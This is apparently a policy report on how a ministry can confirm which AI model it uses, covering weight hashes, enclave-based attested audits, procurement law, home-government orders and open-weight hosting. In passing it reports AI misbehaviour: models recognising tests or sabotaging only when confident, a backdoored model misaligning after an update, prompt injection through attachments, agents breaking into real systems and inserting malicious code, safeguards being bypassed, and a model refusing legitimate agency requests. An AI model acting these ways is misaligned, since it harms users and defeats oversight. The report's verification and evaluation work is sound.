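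Some models say that they think they are being tested. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic found that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Beam's developers compare how often their model makes such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic, reasoning that a large gap would suggest the tests are unrealistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates except on a test of attempts to get around the model's safety training, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so. UK AISI has a related worry about its own alignment tests, because a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it is confident of success.

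The ministry is better placed than a safety institute to run realistic tests. An institute that wants to know whether a model would sabotage research has to invent a scenario, which can look artificial. The ministry can mix real letters from its archive into the daily traffic, where neither the model nor the provider could easily distinguish them from new ones. It should also test in its own language, since *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* notes that earlier studies of whether models recognize tests used only English. However, archived letters only cover situations that citizens have already written about.

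### What a fixed version is worth

Despite these gaps, a ministry that can confirm its version gains a lot. Its acceptance tests remain valid evidence while the measured system stays the same, and every reply an official later checks adds to them. If a citizen complains in March about a strange letter, staff can send the same letter to the same system in June. A second government that uses weights with the same hash can share its findings, as can a state institute that has evaluated those weights.

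A hash also reveals silent changes, because it changes if even a single bit does, whereas a statistical test of the answers raises an alarm only when the difference is large enough. Even small changes can matter. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can answer every possible input identically and still behave differently after the same further training. It also describes a model deliberately trained to pass tests but become misaligned after one harmless-looking update. The paper does not claim that this commonly happens in normal training. A ministry should still not assume that its old test results apply to a lightly updated version, so it needs to know when an update has happened.

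An evaluation by someone else is useful to the ministry only if the evaluator tested the model that the ministry uses. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to connect the two with secure enclaves:

1. If the model needs compressing, an enclave does it and signs a statement that links the hash of the original weights to the hash of the compressed ones.
2. The provider sends its encrypted weights to a new enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
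3. When a customer later sends a prompt, an enclave checks that its weights match the logged hash before answering. It then signs a statement that links the model, the score, the prompt and the reply.

The auditor never sees the weights. The provider cannot train the model on the questions or route them to a better model, because it never sees them. But the model still processes the questions and might recognise them as a test.

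The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. The table compares it with the same processing power outside an enclave and with an uncompressed model on a GPU.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
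| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the work by a factor of about 2.2. The reported factor of 21.7 compares processors without the enclave to the GPU, and with the enclave the gap is about 48. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token letter would take nearly three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that running on GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. The confidential-GPU benchmarks by Asad and Grunseid suggest that the overhead could be much smaller than that.

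Compression is a weak point for the ministry. Schnabl and colleagues treat a test of the compressed model as a reasonable approximation for the full one, but the two setups in the table differ by 7.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this gap to precision and the amount of text the model could take in. The ministry should ask for a test of the exact version it will use.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in confidential mode. The system can sign statements about training, compression, evaluation and answering. A verifier can chain these statements, for example to confirm that the model that wrote a particular reply also achieved a particular score. For an evaluation, the signed evidence contains the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score, along with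 the GPU's own report.

Large test sets often stay on disk, where a hostile host could swap the questions during the run. PAL\*M therefore hashes each question as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together, so the result is the same whatever order the program reads them in. Each hash includes the question's position in the set, so the host cannot reorder the questions without detection.

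The table compares running times without and with these measurements. Both columns for each model include the cost of confidential mode itself.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, without | With | Gemma 3 4B, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 13.15 min | 13.27 min |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13.30 min | 14.41 min |
| Single questions | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 22.1 s | 40.6 s |
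| A session of 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s | 471 s | 490 s |

Nearly all the extra time on single questions goes into hashing the weights, which takes about 27 seconds for Llama's 15 gigabytes. A long session spreads that time over many replies. If the ministry's letters arrived one at a time, measuring the weights again for each would cause a delay that is hard to accept, so the enclave would have to keep the measured weights loaded between letters.

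Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but they exclude physical attacks on the hardware, including those using the interposers with which researchers have copied Intel's attestation keys. A provider with a copied key could forge a good test score as easily as it could forge the model's identity. Even a genuine score only measures how the model did on the test questions, so a high mark in general knowledge is weak evidence of how well it will handle a ministry's letters on housing benefit.

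### What changes while the weights stay the same

Chantasantitam and colleagues write a reply in a conversation as

r = M(T(H ‖ q))

where q is the new message, H is everything said before, T is the tokenizer, M is the model and ‖ joins the texts together. Confirming the weights and the tokenizer fixes M and T. The reply still depends on H and q, which are different every time. Late in a long exchange, H can be many times longer than the new message, and a ministry that tested only single letters has no evidence about such cases. PAL\*M records a hash of the history with each reply, so an official could later confirm what the model had in front of it.

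In practice, the text the model reads also contains material that neither the citizen nor the ministry wrote in that conversation. The system may look up regulations in a database, search the web, read attachments, or keep notes from earlier cases. The ministry wants some of the resulting changes in output. If parliament raises the housing allowance in January, the same weights should produce a different letter in February. But a wrong entry in the database would also change the letter.

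An attacker can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. According to *SilentCall*, much of the research on agent safety studies attacks of this kind, which work through prompts, retrieved content, tool output, or poisoned memory. If the model followed hidden instructions in a citizen's attachment, for example, even a perfect identity check would still pass.

A model's behavior also depends on its surroundings. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is usual in such tests. The weights were not obviously at fault, since the mistake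 lay in what the models could reach and what they had been told about it.

The same caution applies to published evaluation results. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. According to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in configurations that customers could not buy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, a very different setting from a benefits office.

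The ministry can control some of these inputs in the same way as the weights. It can give its collection of regulations a version number and a hash, rerun its tests whenever the collection changes, and store the complete input with every reply. It cannot version or test web search results and citizens' attachments in advance, because their content is new each time.

For those, the ministry can limit what the model can do. It can run the tools on its own servers and decide which ones the model may call. Those limits hold even if the weights contain a trigger nobody has found. An agent that can only draft letters cannot send credentials to an outsider, and an official who reads the draft before it goes out can still correct a wrong decision about someone's housing benefit.

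## What governments have obtained through contracts, law and control of hardware

Attestation, proofs and the release of a reference copy each need the provider's agreement, which a government can make a condition of purchase. Published US and EU procurement rules mostly call for documents instead.

### The American buying rules

In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies what to demand when they buy language models. His memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, carries out an executive order that requires models to be truthful and politically neutral. Its requirements are meant to keep bias out of the answers, not to establish which model produced them.

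Agencies have to ask every vendor for four things:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
3. guides for users
4. a way to report biased answers

An agency that needs more can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and changes a reseller has made, such as extra training or adding its own classifiers. It can also ask whether the vendor has modified the model to comply with another government's regulations. A ministry outside the United States could usefully ask an American provider the same question.

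A vendor that discloses its system prompt in March has not shown that the same prompt is running in June. Vought suggests that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features, but these documents would not show what is running either. The memorandum also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. An agency could request a hash or commitment without going against this advice, but the memorandum does not suggest it.

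If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, but someone has to notice the violation first. Agencies must let their staff report answers that break the two principles. These reports might expose a politically slanted model but would probably not expose a compressed copy. An agency that buys through a reseller also depends on the developer's willingness to pass information along.

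The rules expire after two years unless the budget office extends them, and they do not bind national security systems. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) included them in a May 2026 procurement letter. If this is what the U.S. government asks of its vendors, a smaller foreign customer is unlikely to get technical evidence without negotiating for it.

### Europe's sovereignty levels

The European Commission's rules concentrate on who controls the provider. In October 2025 the Commission published the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a method for grading companies that wanted to sell cloud services to EU institutions. The framework covers eight objectives, including ownership, exposure to foreign law and energy use. A bid receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4, on each objective, and the lowest of these is its overall level.

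The table shows what the three highest levels require for data and AI, according to the European Commission's implementation guidance for the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*.

| Level | Control by parties outside the EU | Requirements for data and AI |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-2 | Indirect | The customer fully controls its data, including encryption, and can obtain logs |
| SEAL-3 | Marginal | The AI is designed in the EU, and logs are recorded there in real time |
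| SEAL-4 | None | Nobody can alter the logs, and European teams carry out audits |

Logs and audits could help the ministry reconstruct how Tuesday's letter came about, but even a log that nobody can alter contains only what the provider's software wrote to it. The criteria include "auditability of AI model usage" and verifiable evidence that a provider has deleted data, but they do not explicitly include evidence of which model processed the data.

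The European Commission graded bids using the companies' answers to 43 questions, their supporting documents and public information. It asked 19 of the questions separately for each technical layer of the service, and it assessed subcontractors and suppliers as well as the bidder. The Commission has since acknowledged that checking the bidders' own declarations took considerable effort, and wants to standardise the evidence.

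In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. Three went to groups that develop their own technology in Europe and reached SEAL-3. The fourth went to a group that is led by the Belgian company Proximus and reached SEAL-2. That group uses services from the French AI developer Mistral and from S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud. According to the Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), the technical environment is based on Google's technology, but only EU companies operate it.

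This contract covers cloud services in general, not a particular foreign model, but it shows what a government can get when the underlying technology is foreign. The customer gets a European operator, access to logs and the right to audit, and relies on documents and promises for the rest. The SEAL-2 requirements allow the service to continue without updates or security patches if the foreign supplier cuts off access. This has one advantage for verification, since the supplier can no longer change the system through updates.

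In June 2026, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would extend a similar approach to public bodies across the EU. Each body would assess its risks and choose one of four levels. The table follows the summary by the Irish law firm William Fry in *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of public workloads | Open to American-owned providers? |
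|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too; protection against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions; a full list of software components; source-code audits of foreign components | About a fifth | Yes, but they may have to separate their European operations |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, with an exception for approved countries | Most of the remainder | In practice, only through a joint venture with an EU partner |
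| 4 | No foreign control over the development or maintenance of any software component; a high-level cybersecurity certificate | About 1% | No |

Level 2 would give customers more technical evidence than either set of rules now in use. A source-code audit might find a hidden instruction that sends one ministry's letters to a cheaper model, while an attestation report on secret software cannot. The audit would cover the program that runs the model but not what the model learned in training, because weights have no source code. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal, and William Fry considers adoption before 2027 unlikely.

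### Orders from the provider's home government

A contract binds the provider but not the state where the provider is based. The best-known example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. It lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad, as ActuIA, a French AI news site, explains.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent, according to PPC Land. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for schools, town halls and other public bodies. Carniaux said he could not guarantee this, heise online reported in *Not sovereign*. ActuIA quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled,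 we provide the data." Microsoft said it would challenge such a demand, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*.

Storing the ministry's letters in Paris would therefore not put them out of reach of US authorities. A provider can hand over readable text only if it has access to it. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds would help protect stored files, and a secure enclave could protect letters during inference. The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, and the testimony does not show that the United States can use it to make a company serve a different model.

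A year later, the American government used a different power to interrupt a model service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government's letter gave no specifics about the national security concern. When Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government had not made the order public.

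Buying the model through another company's cloud did not protect customers from losing access. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A government with a complete record of which model it had been using would still have lost access.

The model also came back with a different filter. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it worked with the government to train a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8,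 with a notice to the user. Customers around the world regained access on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

A ministry in another country that had approved Fable 5 on 10 June would have received a different configuration in July, partly because of the provider's home government. The company announced the change, and the new filter was aimed at cybersecurity requests, so it would rarely affect letters about housing benefit. The episode shows that a home government can affect both access to a model and the filter around it within three weeks. It does not show that a government has secretly changed a model for foreign customers.

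Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. American authorities could presumably demand the data during that time.

The proposed European law tries to deal with both risks at Level 3. According to Agence Europe, a country could qualify for the exception only if its authorities cannot use control over the provider to access data unlawfully or force a service interruption. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American companies would find it very difficult to reach the highest levels while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

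### Can a vendor alter a model it has delivered?

The most detailed public evidence on this comes from a dispute between Anthropic and its own government. The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage, and Anthropic sued.

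The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior official. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. It described how the department received Claude Gov, a version for national security customers:

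1. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and it runs on a partner's platform.
2. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and people.
3. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read the prompts.
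4. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the department has to test and install it.

The government did not dispute the lack of access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael asserted on 17 March that Anthropic would probably alter or switch off the model, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the department was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Anthropic's own account does not rule this out, since its brief to an appeals court said it could influence the department's models only before deployment (Anthropic, 2026).

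This is good evidence that a government can stop a vendor from silently changing a model if the model runs on infrastructure the vendor cannot reach. Ramasamy had an obvious interest in the outcome, but so did the department, which had strong reason to contradict him if it could. A ministry that uses an ordinary hosted model does not have this protection.

The evidence on hidden behaviour is much weaker. In August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found nothing in the record to explain why testing before deployment would not be enough to find hidden biases, and observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to introduce unwanted functions through updates undetected. But the court was deciding whether the department had grounds to treat Anthropic as a saboteur, not whether the department's tests would detect sabotage, and research on backdoors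 gives a reason to doubt that they would.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal and that a case about a second designation was pending in another court. At a hearing in that case in May, one of the judges, Karen Henderson, said she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

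The version of a model a government receives also affects what the government can use it for. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A foreign health ministry could easily meet the same refusals, and would need to know which version it had bought to be able to explain them.

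### The nationality of the roots of trust

If a government relies on attestation instead of running the servers itself, it depends on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are as exposed to American pressure as an American AI company is. There is no public case of the United States making a chip maker certify a false attestation key, but the government could not detect such a key from the attestation report.

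SEAL-4, a level on the European Commission's own scale, requires a complete European supply chain, from chips to software. In its lessons from the tender, the Commission concluded that the level is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign hardware, and it suggested relaxing the requirements for a time.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit documents. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence for the allegation.

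The exchange ended with an accusation and a denial, and outsiders had no good way to test either one. China's regulator had to ask for documents even though China is a major power with its own chip industry, and a smaller government is in a weaker position.

Running the servers at home reduces this dependence, even if the chips are still American, because the ministry's own staff can check the weights file on a separate computer instead of relying on remote attestation. A hidden remote control in a chip would also be harder to exploit in a building with no outside connection. The ministry would still have to trust the chips' arithmetic, but it could check some results against another manufacturer's hardware.

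### What state institutes have tested

A ministry may not have the staff to test a foreign model, but a state institute might. How useful the results are to the ministry depends partly on whether the institute downloaded the weights or tested a model on the provider's servers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could download the weights when it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. Anyone who runs the same weights can use that finding, whichever company hosts them. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own app, because the company can add prompts and filters there.

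Foreign institutes depend on the provider for access to closed American models. Anthropic says that UK AISI, the American government and several private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the model launched. The safeguards include separate classifiers, so testing them requires the provider's system and not just the weights.

Even an accurate evaluation can quickly become outdated. UK AISI did its work on Fable 5 before the June suspension, and the model returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but it names no institute outside the United States that tested the new ones. A British ministry that relied on the prelaunch tests would have had results for a filter that had since changed. The weights may well have been the same, but UK AISI had no public hash to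 check them against.

Anthropic has promised the American government expanded early access to powerful models and their safeguards, as well as technical staff to work with government evaluators. The American government may therefore know considerably more about a model than a foreign government that uses it. The foreign government could ask for the same access for its own institute, and for a commitment to the tested weights that its ministry could later check.

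### Running open weights at home

A state that downloads public weights and runs them itself can establish which model it is using and how it is configured without the provider's help. The provider's home government can stop the release of new versions, but it cannot switch off a copy already on the ministry's servers. If the ministry had been using an open model in June 2026, an order like the one against Fable 5 would not have interrupted its letters.

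For many uses, choosing an open-weight model over a closed one now means giving up fairly little capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

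A three-month lag probably matters little for letters about housing benefit. A ministry that was satisfied with a leading model in the summer could have an open model of similar overall ability by December, although benchmark scores may not reflect how well a model writes in the ministry's language. The lag matters more to a cyber defence agency, because attackers may be using the newer model.

Running the model also takes equipment and skilled staff. Just holding Kimi K2, an older model in the same family, takes 554 gigabytes of memory, or at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A working service needs more memory for conversations and spare machines in case of breakdowns. The ministry's staff would have to install security updates, maintain the filter and decide when a newer model justifies repeating the tests.

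They would also have to do much of the assessment that a vendor's documents would otherwise support. Vought exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences from the contract rules, since there may be no vendor to sign a contract. Agencies should instead check such models themselves before using them. For a small country, a shared national service might be more realistic than a separate one in each ministry. The other ministries would then have to trust the agency that runs it, but that agency would be part of their own government and subject to their own courts.

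A government that avoids American providers and runs the strongest open model will currently depend on a Chinese developer instead. Controlling its own copy does not remove any political slant or hidden trigger that the developer may have trained in. The ministry could choose a European model from Mistral, but would first have to test whether it writes good enough letters.
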